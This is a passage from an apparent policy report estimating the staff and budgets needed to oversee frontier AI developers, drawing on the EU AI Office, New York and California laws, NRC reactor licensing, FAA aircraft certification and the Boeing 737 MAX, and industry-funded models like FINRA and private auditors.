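
The 2026 figure is lower mainly because the Commission assumed that the 48 contract staff and experts would work for only half of that year. In 2027 each of them would cost about €101,000, and the full budget comes to €146,000 per FTE. At Transformer's exchange rate that is about $173,000, less than 40% of the $456,000 in the Institute for Progress estimate. Lower pay explains much of the gap. The statement also includes no money for information technology, so the money for any large computing bill would have to come from another budget.

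The estimate is weak on workload. The Commission lists what the staff would do, including examining training data and source code, handling complaints and incidents, and imposing penalties. It doesn't say how many systems they would supervise, and lists that number as something to measure later. It also did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. So the 53 posts rest on officials' judgement, much like the American staff numbers.

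The final law is narrower than the proposal. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, it leaves AI systems used by courts, police, border agencies and financial institutions, among others, to national authorities. The 53 posts may therefore be slightly more than the remaining tasks require.

The Commission justified the 38 posts by the new tasks, so they are not extra staff for overseeing frontier models, although they are easy to misread that way. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis expects about 40 new positions in the two enforcement units during 2027, which are almost certainly the same 38 posts. If all 15 redeployed staff came from those two units, the number left for the units' existing work would fall from 71 to 56.

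The Commission also planned to fund the posts without new money, by moving funds within its Digital Europe programme and, in 2027, by drawing on that programme's AI budget. None of the funding would come from fees on developers.

### Contracted evaluation work

The AI Office buys some expertise from outside. In 2025 it issued a tender worth €9.08 million for help assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the tender's six lots each cover one type of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and wider social harms. The cyber lot is worth €2 million, and the weapons and loss-of-control lots are worth €1.8 million each, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*.

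The American research group FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the weapons lot, and *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the work as lasting three years. If the other lots last as long, the contracts come to about €3 million a year. At the prices in FAS's memo on contractor-run centres, that would pay for two or three full evaluations a year. The contractors are also supposed to hold workshops on how each risk might arise and to build new tests, so the office will probably get fewer.

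The contracts and 71 staff, at €146,000 per person, together cost about €13.4 million a year, or $16 million. That is close to the fiscal 2026 funding of CAISI, which has no rules to enforce. The estimate leaves out computing, the 60 outside scientists on the panel, and help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, so the actual cost is higher.

### The dispute over staff numbers

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, has been the most persistent critic of the AI Office's staffing. In December 2024, only about 30 of the office's 85 staff were working on implementing the law. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) called for more than 200 staff in the office's regulation and safety units by the end of 2025. Voss took the number from the team that enforces the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission had promised to expand to 200 people.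 The two AI units have since reached about a third of his target.

The comparison with online platforms is reasonable for legal work, since both teams investigate very large companies, but it is less useful for testing. A platform regulator doesn't have to find out whether a product can help someone build a weapon, and the services it oversees change more slowly than frontier models.

The think tank Pour Demain proposed having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites this figure and agrees that the office has too few people for its mandate. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have since asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, reported in AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The safety unit has 36 people, so they want it to more than quadruple in about four years. The office's whole staff grew by about two-thirds between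 the end of 2024 and 2026, which suggests that 160 is possible but would take sustained effort.

At the Commission's cost per post, 160 people would cost about €23 million a year and 200 would cost €29 million. The EU could easily afford either, but it would have more trouble finding 160 qualified Europeans who will accept the pay.

The Commission's main reply came from Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, after a Polish member asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on models like Anthropic's Mythos. She said that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, and that companies would have to provide information and access from August (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Her answer does not show whether 40 is enough. The financial statement addresses the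 question more directly, calling existing staff levels sufficient for the office's existing scope, but it was published nine months before enforcement began. In October 2026, Voss was still unsatisfied and said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

Critics often point to Britain's larger team, and their figures lower the estimate of what the British institute spends per person. Transformer reports that UK AISI said it had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. That total is roughly double the 125 to 140 estimated from its technical headcount. With 250 staff, a £60 million budget comes to about $322,000 per person, which is below the Institute for Progress's rate. The smaller staff estimate put spending per person well above that rate.

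### New York and California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They also send the office summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. The office will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year from 2027. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law appropriates no money and charges developers no fee.

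New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the largest must also file a disclosure statement. The office can write rules, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers will pay for the office through assessments, much as banks and insurers pay for the rest of the department.

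Neither law sets a number of staff, so these estimates are rough guesses based on the duties each law assigns. California's emergency office already runs a warning centre around the clock, so three AI specialists might be enough to handle the reports. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $351,360 per person, they would cost about $1 million a year. New York's office has more to do, and might need four people to write rules and two to follow each of the seven leading American companies. Those 18 people would cost about $6.3 million a year, or $900,000 per company. State salaries are probably lower, and either guess could be off by half. Neither guess includes the attorney general's lawyers.

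| | EU AI Office | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives reports from developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can require access to test a model | Yes | No | No |
| Who seeks or imposes penalties | The Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Do developers pay? | No | Yes | No |
| Staff | 71 | 18 (guess) | 3 (guess) |

### The cost of checking a report

If a developer reports that its new model gives no real help to someone making a biological weapon, an official could read the report and its supporting documents in about a week. Repeating the tests can take roughly 100 times as much labour, because the staffing in FAS's memo works out at two to two and a half years of one person's work for each evaluation.

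If the seven leading American companies each released two frontier models a year, one person could read the reports on all 14 in a few months. Testing all 14 models would take 27 to 35 people, nearly all of the AI Office's safety unit. The office doesn't have to test every model, and will presumably reserve testing for cases where the documents look doubtful. New York and California don't have the option of testing models, so they would have to rely on whistleblowers, outside researchers or a lawsuit to discover that a report was false.

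The EU's staffing also suggests roughly how many people enforcement adds to testing. The AI Office's regulation unit is 75% to 100% of the size of its safety unit. The Institute for Progress plan would have 39 people monitoring the field and running tests, so at a similar ratio it would need another 30 to 38 staff for enforcement, costing $11 million to $13 million a year. This may be too high for frontier models alone, because the EU's regulation unit also works on rules for other kinds of AI. It could also be too low, because the AI Office has had its powers for only four months and has yet to defend a fine against a frontier developer in court, which could take many more lawyers.

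## Staffing at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and in FAA aircraft certification

People who want the government to license frontier AI models often cite nuclear power and aviation as precedents, and Anthropic has called for aviation-style rules. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has requested 2,606 full-time-equivalent staff for fiscal 2027. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has requested 45,828, but probably only about 1,500 of them certify aircraft designs and oversee the factories. Scaling the two regulators' staffing down to five AI developers gives estimates from 5 to 500 people, depending mostly on how often a developer would need a completely new approval.

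### The NRC's staff, budget and fees

The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* requests $892.3 million, down from $971.5 million and 2,802 FTEs in 2026. The request comes to about $342,000 per FTE, including contracts and travel, a quarter less than the $456,000 in the Institute for Progress estimate for CAISI. Nuclear engineers cost less than AI researchers, and the NRC doesn't have to run frontier models.

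Companies would pay $756.2 million of the budget, or 85%, through fees. They would pay an annual fee of about $5.2 million for each operating reactor. They also pay by the hour when they apply for a licence or a change to one. The NRC raised its standard rate to $337 an hour for fiscal 2026 and set a reduced rate of $154 for advanced reactors.

At 1,800 working hours a year, $337 an hour comes to about $607,000 per reviewer, far more than the $342,000 average. The hourly rate has to cover managers, buildings and computer systems as well as the reviewer.

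The NRC expects to oversee 95 power reactors in 2027. The table shows how it would divide its staff for operating reactors.

| Work on operating reactors | FTEs | FTEs per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight, including inspections | 445 | 4.7 |
| Licensing | 303 | 3.2 |
| Supervisors and programme support | 283 | 3.0 |
| Research | 88 | 0.9 |
| Event response | 54 | 0.6 |
| Training | 48 | 0.5 |
| Writing rules | 26 | 0.3 |
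| International and other work | 29 | 0.3 |
| Share of agency-wide support | 346 | 3.6 |
| **Total** | **1,622** | **17.1** |

The full cost is $555.2 million, or $5.8 million per reactor. Both averages are slightly too high because about 30 of the 1,622 FTEs work on research reactors and similar facilities.

Of the oversight staff, 280 inspect the power reactors and assess their safety performance, about three for each reactor. Some of them are resident inspectors, who work at a plant full time. These 280 make up 17% of the staff in the table, so a budget for AI oversight that counted only inspectors could be too low by a factor of five or six.

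### The review of NuScale's reactor

NuScale Power, an American company, designed a small reactor that cools itself by natural circulation instead of pumps. The company's application shows how much work a regulator may have to do to approve one new design.

NuScale talked to the NRC for eight years before applying and paid more than $11 million for 43,000 hours of staff time in that period, according to a company statement quoted by Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*. It applied on December 31, 2016, and the NRC accepted the application in March 2017. The application had 12,000 pages, and NuScale supplied more than two million additional pages for audits, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*.

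The NRC finished its safety evaluation of NuScale's reactor design in August 2020, within the planned 42 months. It then had to write the approval into federal regulations, and published the final rule, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), in January 2023, six years after NuScale applied.

NuScale said the first phase of the review took 115,000 hours. Slides from the industry's trade association, NEI (2018), put the bill after 14 months at $29 million and the expected final bill at $55 million to $65 million. At about $256 an hour, the rate NuScale had paid before applying, $29 million would cover about 113,000 hours, close to NuScale's figure. The expected final bill would cover 215,000 to 254,000 hours.

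That would put NuScale near the top of the historical range. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives a range of 108,000 to 257,104 hours for six design certifications, with an average of 179,395. At 1,800 hours per person per year, the average is about 100 person-years. NuScale's review would come to 120 to 140 person-years, plus 24 for the earlier talks. The NRC would have needed 35 to 41 people working full time on this design for three and a half years.

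NuScale had not finished its design when it applied. The NRC explains in *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) that the company was still testing a valve system in the emergency cooling equipment. The tests led to design changes mid-review, and the staff had to revisit work they had already done. They tracked 29 especially difficult issues, including some of this kind.

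The NRC also managed its time poorly. It gave NuScale a schedule but no estimate of the hours the review would take, and it noticed too late that it was exceeding its internal estimates. Specialists in separate branches didn't always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor, so some spent too long on minor points. In the last phases of the review, managers checked spending every two weeks and kept to a revised estimate.

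The NRC had not routinely estimated the staff time for earlier reviews. If an established nuclear regulator had trouble predicting the hours for a single reactor, Congress shouldn't expect a precise forecast from CAISI, which has existed for three years. But Congress could ask CAISI to record the hours it spends on each model and base its next estimate on them.

NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours on its application. By that count, the NRC spent roughly one hour for every seven or eight of NuScale's. The NRC could not have reviewed the application with so few people if NuScale had not produced most of the evidence.

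The NRC's review of a larger version of the reactor took 22 months, a little over half as long as the 41-month technical review of the first design. The NRC accepted the application in July 2023 and approved it in May 2025. The review finished two months early and under budget, and the new design drew partly on the old one, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The comparison is with the first technical review alone because the second approval did not require a new regulation.

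A licence amendment for a change to an existing reactor has taken the NRC between 30 and 1,819 hours, with an average of 263. The average design certification takes nearly 700 times as many hours.

### The NRC's cuts and reforms in 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now trying to do more licensing with fewer people. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reform in Executive Order 14300. The NRC is reviewing all its regulations and guidance, has adopted 12- and 18-month schedules for licensing reviews, and in February 2026 announced a large reorganisation.

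In fiscal 2025, 335 employees left the NRC and 105 joined. The share of staff leaving rose to 12.4%, from 7.6% the year before, partly because of a government-wide programme that let employees agree to resign or retire at a later date. It expected to lose a net 160 more employees in 2026.

The NRC's request for 2027 would cut a further 196 FTEs, including 40 from the oversight of operating facilities. The agency also plans to review seven applications to build advanced reactors, and FedScoop reports that demand for electricity from AI data centres is adding to the pressure. The NRC expects streamlined inspections and faster reviews to compensate for the cuts. NuScale's second review suggests that some of the savings are real, but the NRC was already familiar with the design.

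The NRC has budgeted 15 FTEs in 2027 to certify a small reactor, probably Westinghouse's AP300. If the review took two years at that level, it would use 30 person-years, less than a third of the historical average. This may be possible because the AP300 is a smaller version of a reactor that the NRC has already certified. Until the NRC finishes the review, the figure is not a reliable basis for estimating the staff needed for a new kind of reactor or for AI.

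The figure of 17 full-time-equivalent staff per reactor reflects staffing at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the middle of an experiment. The 2025 budget paid for about 20 per reactor.

The 2024 ADVANCE Act gave the NRC special hiring authority, but the agency has not used the main powers because it was expecting to reorganise. The NRC recruits well at entry level but struggles to keep staff after years of training, when they are most valuable to private employers. It says it cannot match private pay "dollar-for-dollar". CAISI would face the same problem with a much wider pay gap and less time to train staff.

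Funding an agency through applicants' fees can also make hiring harder. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, found that the NRC cannot easily hire and train staff before it receives the applications whose fees will pay for them, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC fees must change to enable innovation, says panel*. An AI overseer funded the same way would have the same problem, so it would need some money that didn't depend on applications.

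### Aircraft certification within the FAA

The FAA's size is a poor guide to the cost of approving a technology, because most of the $22.4 billion it requests in its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* is for air traffic control, airports and equipment. Its aviation safety organisation would get $1.84 billion and 7,605 full-time-equivalent staff, but it also oversees pilots, mechanics, airlines and repair stations.

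The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, which approves the designs of aircraft and engines and oversees their production, is the part of the agency that most resembles an AI regulator. Congress gave it $379.2 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *FY27 THUD Appropriations Letter*. That is less than 2% of the FAA's budget. At the safety organisation's average of about $241,000 per FTE, it would pay for around 1,575 people. Engineers probably cost more than the average, so the real number may be nearer 1,400.

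The FAA does not charge applicants for these approvals (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Unlocking Nuclear Innovation through NRC Fee Reform*, 2023), whereas the NRC charges them the full cost of a review. A company pays the FAA nothing extra for a slow or badly prepared application, although the delay can be very expensive.

Every year the FAA has to send Congress a plan that compares its actual safety staff with the number it expects to need. The *FY2021 Aviation Safety Workforce Plan* (2021), the fourteenth update, accounts for changes in the aircraft fleet and the number of flights. CAISI could publish a similar forecast at little cost, based on the number of frontier models, the tests each one needs and the hours each test took the year before. Lawmakers had no such forecast when they argued over $20 million and $100 million in June.

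### Boeing's delegates and the 737 MAX

The Aircraft Certification Service can be fairly small because the FAA delegates some of the work. Under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, it authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs, run inspections and issue certificates on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they act for the government when they make a finding.

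According to public accounts from the time of the inquiries into Boeing's 737 MAX, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people and Boeing had about 1,500 delegates, or about 33 delegates per overseer. The FAA would have had to roughly double its whole certification service to replace all the delegates with its own employees. At today's average cost per employee, 1,500 more staff would cost the FAA about $360 million a year for Boeing alone. Delegation saves less than this because many delegates spend only part of their time on FAA work, but the saving is still large.

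Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Several inquiries then examined how the FAA had approved the plane.

An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. The panel thought delegation could work safely if the FAA was sufficiently involved, and it recommended a review of whether the FAA office that oversees Boeing had enough experienced engineers.

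The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that some Boeing delegates knew of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and judged the result catastrophic, but did not tell the FAA about it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they felt undue pressure. The report also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts on safety questions after Boeing objected.

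In 2020 the Senate Commerce Committee reported on information about the FAA from 57 whistleblowers, who described poor training, improper certification and managers who undermined front-line inspectors. A later report by the committee's Democratic staff found that the FAA was often understaffed and sometimes lacked the ability to certify complex aircraft systems, according to AirInsight's *Whistleblower report critical of FAA oversight on Boeing*.

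The later Senate Commerce Committee report describes a clear case of the conflict of interest. A man named Kucera had to test General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf while preparing the same engines to pass the tests. More FAA staff would not have removed that conflict, although they might have spotted it sooner.

There is no evidence that the FAA would have caught the problem with MCAS if it had had one overseer for every 20 or 15 delegates instead of every 33, because the people who knew about the test did not pass the information on. The FAA needed a few engineers who understood the whole flight-control system well enough to ask about it, and managers who would support them against Boeing.

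### The 2020 reform law and FAA staffing since

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Boeing had been choosing its own delegates, and the law required the FAA to approve each of them and assign its own specialists to advise them. Manufacturers had to disclose more about safety-critical systems, including software that moves an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command, and could face penalties for pressuring delegates. The law also authorised extra money to recruit and keep technical staff.

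It also called for an outside panel on safety culture. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* made 53 recommendations after more than 250 interviews and seven surveys. Even after the reforms, some Boeing delegates doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

Concerns about manufacturing also led congressional leaders to ask the Transportation Department's inspector general to examine the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories. In January 2024, before the audit was finished, a panel covering a door-sized opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The audit, *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024), notes that Congress, the FAA and the inspector general had all received complaints about manufacturing defects and undue pressure on Boeing staff. The Congressional Research Service (December 2024) still listed obstacles to effective oversight, including heavy reliance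 on delegation and trouble recruiting, keeping and training inspectors.

Staffing has since fallen. In fiscal 2025, the FAA hired 60 safety engineers and lost 91, and hired 338 inspectors and lost 424, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* (2026). The whole safety organisation had 7,477 employees in January 2026, according to the FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026). Its budget supported 7,711 full-time equivalents in 2025 and 7,482 in 2026.

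The FAA planned to hire 90 engineers and 351 inspectors in 2026. If as many people left as in 2025, it would still end the year with one fewer engineer and 73 fewer inspectors.

For 2027 the FAA wants 24 new posts in aircraft certification and 21 for overseeing airlines and other operators, at a cost of $5.3 million. The 24 posts would increase the certification service's staff by less than 2%. The FAA says its backlog of aircraft certifications is growing and that it intends to put more inspectors on the factory floor at Boeing and its suppliers. It is still having trouble building up the expert staff that the inquiries said it needed, even after two crashes, a reform law and a near-disaster in the air.

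### An illustration with five AI developers

The table applies the two regulators' rates to five frontier developers to illustrate the arithmetic, not to recommend a staffing level or budget. It assumes that each developer releases one major new model a year, and that a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year and costs $456,000, the rate in the Institute for Progress estimate.

| Work to copy | Rate at the regulator | Staff for five developers | Annual cost ($ million) |
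|---|---|---|---|
| NRC's longest licence amendment, once a year per developer | 1,819 hours each | 5 | 2 |
| NRC reactor inspections | 2.9 FTEs per reactor | 15 | 7 |
| All NRC work on operating reactors | 17.1 FTEs per reactor | 85 | 39 |
| FAA office overseeing Boeing | 45 staff for one company | 225 | 103 |
| NRC design certification, once a year per developer | 179,395 hours each | 498 | 227 |

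The first and last rows describe the same event, a developer releasing a new model. The regulator needs only five people if it treats the model as a change to something it has already approved, but about a hundred times as many if it treats every model as a new design. The FRONTIER Act would leave part of this decision to the regulator, which would have to define which changes require a developer to report again. Congress can't estimate the staff for a licensing system until somebody decides when a model counts as a new design.

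Most new models would probably fall between those extremes. A new model from the same company is often trained in a similar way, and testers can reuse some of their tools. If reviewing it took half the work of a first review, as the time spent on NuScale's second application might suggest, five such reviews a year would need about 250 people. But a model can gain dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked even when the design has barely changed, a kind of surprise that reactor designers seldom face.

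Of the five rows, the Boeing office most resembles oversight of a large AI company, because Boeing has many products and keeps changing them, whereas a reactor is a single installation. But the office's staff of 45 may be a poor guide to the number needed per AI company, because the inquiries criticised the office's expertise and the 1,500 delegates did most of the detailed work.

The third row's figure of 85 people is too low for a different reason. Some jobs take about the same number of people whether there are five companies or 95. At the NRC's rates, an AI regulator would have about three people for emergencies, five for research and one or two for writing rules, but keeping just one emergency desk open around the clock takes five people.

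If the AI regulator needed those three teams at the NRC's full size, they would have 168 people instead of nine, and the regulator's total staff would rise from 85 to about 245. That is probably too many, because the NRC's teams serve 95 reactors. Still, the difference shows that a ratio of staff to companies is a poor way to estimate staffing when there are so few companies, because an AI regulator would spend much of its money on tests, rules and emergency cover that it would need even with only one developer.

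### Standards, inspections and reliance on the company

Frontier AI differs most from nuclear power and aviation in lacking established standards. When the NRC reviews a reactor, it can compare the design with detailed written requirements, and engineers broadly agree on how to calculate whether a pipe will hold. No similar agreement exists on how to show that an AI model is safe, so an AI regulator would have to do research while reviewing models. Even after half a century of regulating reactors, the NRC plans to put 134 FTEs into research on operating and new reactors in 2027.

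Physical inspection makes nuclear oversight more expensive than AI oversight in some ways and easier in others. Inspectors have to travel to plants to look at equipment, but they know how many reactors there are, and the reactors stay in place. A developer can change an AI model overnight, and a thief could copy its weights without anything obviously going missing. Testers can't safely try to make a working reactor fail, but they can do this thousands of times with a model, as long as they contain it.

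The speed at which AI models are developed is harder to adapt to. NuScale waited 41 months for its technical approval. Lionel Tarassenko described a pace of three generations of frontier models a year to the House of Lords, which would mean ten generations in that time. Hiring more people would not speed up an AI regulator enough, because many of the steps have to happen in order. The regulator would probably have to approve a company's testing and safety procedures in advance, and then check individual models more quickly.

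An AI evaluation currently takes far less labour than a reactor review. FAS's memo on contractor-run centres implies two to two and a half person-years per evaluation, compared with 100 for the average reactor design certification. But an evaluation only measures a model's abilities and safeguards, whereas a reactor applicant has to show that the whole design is acceptably safe, including in accidents that have never happened. If a law required AI developers to make a similar case before releasing a model, the labour needed for each review would move towards the nuclear figure.

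The NRC and the FAA most resemble an AI regulator in their dependence on the companies they oversee. NuScale's engineers did most of the testing and analysis, and the NRC had to wait when that work wasn't finished. Boeing's delegates knew things about MCAS that the FAA didn't. An AI developer has the same advantage, because its staff trained the model, can examine every version of it, and know which results they left out of the published documents.

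Delegation would therefore be an obvious way to keep an AI regulator small. If each of the five developers had 100 employees authorised to make findings for the government, the FAA's old ratio would call for only three overseers per company, costing about $7 million a year in total. Three people could check that the delegates had followed the agreed procedures, but they would be unlikely to find a problem the delegates had missed or kept quiet about unless they could repeat the most important tests themselves and had free access to the model.

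Those few overseers would have to be among the most experienced people in the field, with enough job security to tell a powerful company that it was wrong. The FAA's trouble keeping engineers suggests that finding such people would be harder than securing the $7 million.

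## Company proposals and oversight paid for by industry

The companies that build frontier AI have published their own plans for overseeing it. Most of the plans would have private bodies do some of the work and industry pay some of the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his in July. None of the three plans estimates the cost or headcount of overseeing developers. With today's number of companies, moving tests to private auditors would probably save the government only 10 to 18 staff, because officials would still have to license the auditors, check them for conflicts of interest and repeat some of their tests.

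### What the companies proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) relies most on CAISI, which would test the most capable models before release once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. Developers would also hire an outside auditor every year, and CAISI-certified assessors would periodically examine the developers' security and how far AI was automating their research. OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI "sufficient funding", faster hiring and access to classified computers.

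Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) gives the main role to private evaluators. Each large developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an evaluator with no financial interest in the company would publish a review of the report. A government agency would check that the reports were complete and that the evaluator was qualified and had enough time and access. The agency could seek fines, stop further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

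Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency's power, such as making it go to court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk. Under the second limit, the agency would need fewer testers but would depend on the evaluators' conclusions.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for aviation-style testing, in which the government could block or reverse a release. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, none of which concerns funding. Parekh (2026) summarises them in *AI*. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. The government or licensed private testers could block releases and internal training. Like bank supervisors, outside evaluators would work inside the companies,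 with much the same access as employees. A company would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait.

Google's proposal, which Hassabis sets out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, is for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Companies would share their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Later, models would have to pass the body's tests before release in the United States. Hassabis says funding would have to be "substantial" and would probably come mostly from industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the first day.

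Days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That was optimistic, since UK AISI, even with government backing, took eleven months to grow from one AI researcher to just over 30.

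### Deadlines and the number of testers

A short deadline requires more staff even if the amount of work stays the same. The FAS memo on contractor-run centres implies that one evaluation takes 2 to 2.5 person-years. Finishing it in Hassabis's 30 days would take 24 to 30 people, while finishing in 60 to 90 days would take 8 to 15. A body that built most of its tests in advance could manage with fewer people, although some work has to wait until the model arrives.

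The Institute for Progress plan would give CAISI 39 people to monitor the field and run tests. They could finish one evaluation in 30 days, but not two at the same time. If the seven leading American companies released 14 models a year at random times, about one month in three would have two or more releases. Companies often time their releases to compete, so such months would probably be more common.

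OpenAI's deadline rule matters most in those months. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead, or matching its funding to the number of evaluations. OpenAI does say CAISI should get new duties only with the staff and money to carry them out. Its rule would also stop a slow agency from holding up every new product.

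Still, the extension seems better, because a shortage of testers would delay the companies' products and so give the companies a reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget. Under OpenAI's rule, Congress could quietly make compulsory testing optional by cutting that budget.

Khan also argues that with $100 million a year, expert staff and classified facilities would be harder to pay for than computing, because testers only have to run a finished model, which is much cheaper than training one. The argument holds for a single test, but less well for the long, repeated tests that newer models need.

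### FINRA and the audit regulator

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that licenses brokers, writes and enforces rules for them, and watches the markets for manipulation. Its members fund it through fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a similar body that inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises both.

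The figures in the table are approximate and refer to 2024 or 2025.

| | FINRA | PCAOB | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $1.4 billion | $400 million | $2.1 billion |
| Staff | 4,200 | 900 | 4,500 |
| Budget per employee | $333,000 | $444,000 | $467,000 |
| Firms it regulates | 3,200 brokerages | 1,500 audit firms | Many kinds |
| Main source of money | Brokerages | Listed companies | Fees on sales of securities |

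The PCAOB's spending per employee is close to the $456,000 in the Institute for Progress estimate, which suggests that a private AI overseer would not be much cheaper per person than a public one. The total size of the PCAOB or FINRA is not much of a guide to how large an AI overseer would need to be. FINRA has about 1.3 employees per brokerage, a ratio that would give an overseer of seven AI companies a staff of nine.

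The SEC is larger than FINRA and the PCAOB, although only a small part of its staff supervises them. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and the PCAOB's budget, and it appoints the PCAOB's board. An AI standards body would also need a public supervisor. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it has only about 30 people and would have to grow before it could judge the work of a private body several times its size.

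Government agencies can also charge industry for oversight. The SEC's fees offset the money that Congress gives it, and nuclear companies pay 85% of the NRC's budget. The better argument for a private body is that it can pay its staff more. The PCAOB's chair had a salary of about $670,000 in 2024, more than three times the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. A private AI overseer could match OpenAI's salaries for evaluators, which CAISI can't do without special hiring authority.

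An AI overseer would also have far fewer companies to charge than FINRA, which can risk upsetting any one of its 3,200 brokerages. If seven AI companies shared an $84 million budget equally, each would pay $12 million, and losing one would cost the overseer a seventh of its income. Equal shares would also be hard on smaller developers. For a company with $500 million in annual AI revenue, the level at which Anthropic's proposed rules could begin to apply, $12 million would be 2.4% of that revenue. Charging in proportion to revenue would be fairer, but the overseer would then depend heavily on the two or three largest companies.

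The PCAOB avoids part of this problem because most of its money comes from listed companies, not from the audit firms it inspects. An AI overseer could likewise charge large business customers of frontier models. The fee has to be compulsory whoever pays it, because a company that could withdraw its money could threaten to do so after a bad report.

Industry funding does not protect a regulator from politics either. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped that provision.

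### Independent verification organizations

The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act would both leave audits of frontier developers to licensed private firms called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The auditors would work for these firms, unlike the FAA's delegates at Boeing, who are Boeing employees, but the developer would still pay them.

At the prices in FAS's memo, 14 evaluations a year would cost $18 million to $24 million, or about $2.6 million to $3.4 million for each of seven developers. This money would not appear in the federal budget. The government would still have to supervise the auditors, and the table gives a rough guess at the staff needed to supervise six licensed IVOs.

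| Government job | Basis for the guess | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| License auditors and renew licences | Six IVOs | 2 |
| Check auditors' funding, shareholdings and former employers | Six IVOs | 2 |
| Assign auditors, collect fees and rate the work | 14 audits a year | 2 |
| Review audit reports | Two people for a month on each | 3 |
| Repeat some of the evaluations | One in four | 8 |
| **Total** | | **17** |

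If the government ran all 14 evaluations itself, it would need 27 to 35 testers. With IVOs, it would need 10 to 18 fewer, saving about $5 million to $8 million a year at $456,000 per person, but industry would spend $18 million or more. Both arrangements would also need lawyers and standards writers.

Nearly half of the 17 staff would repeat auditors' tests. Without them the saving would be much larger, but the government could not tell whether an auditor's results were right. It would also have nobody experienced enough to step in if an auditor failed or lost its licence.

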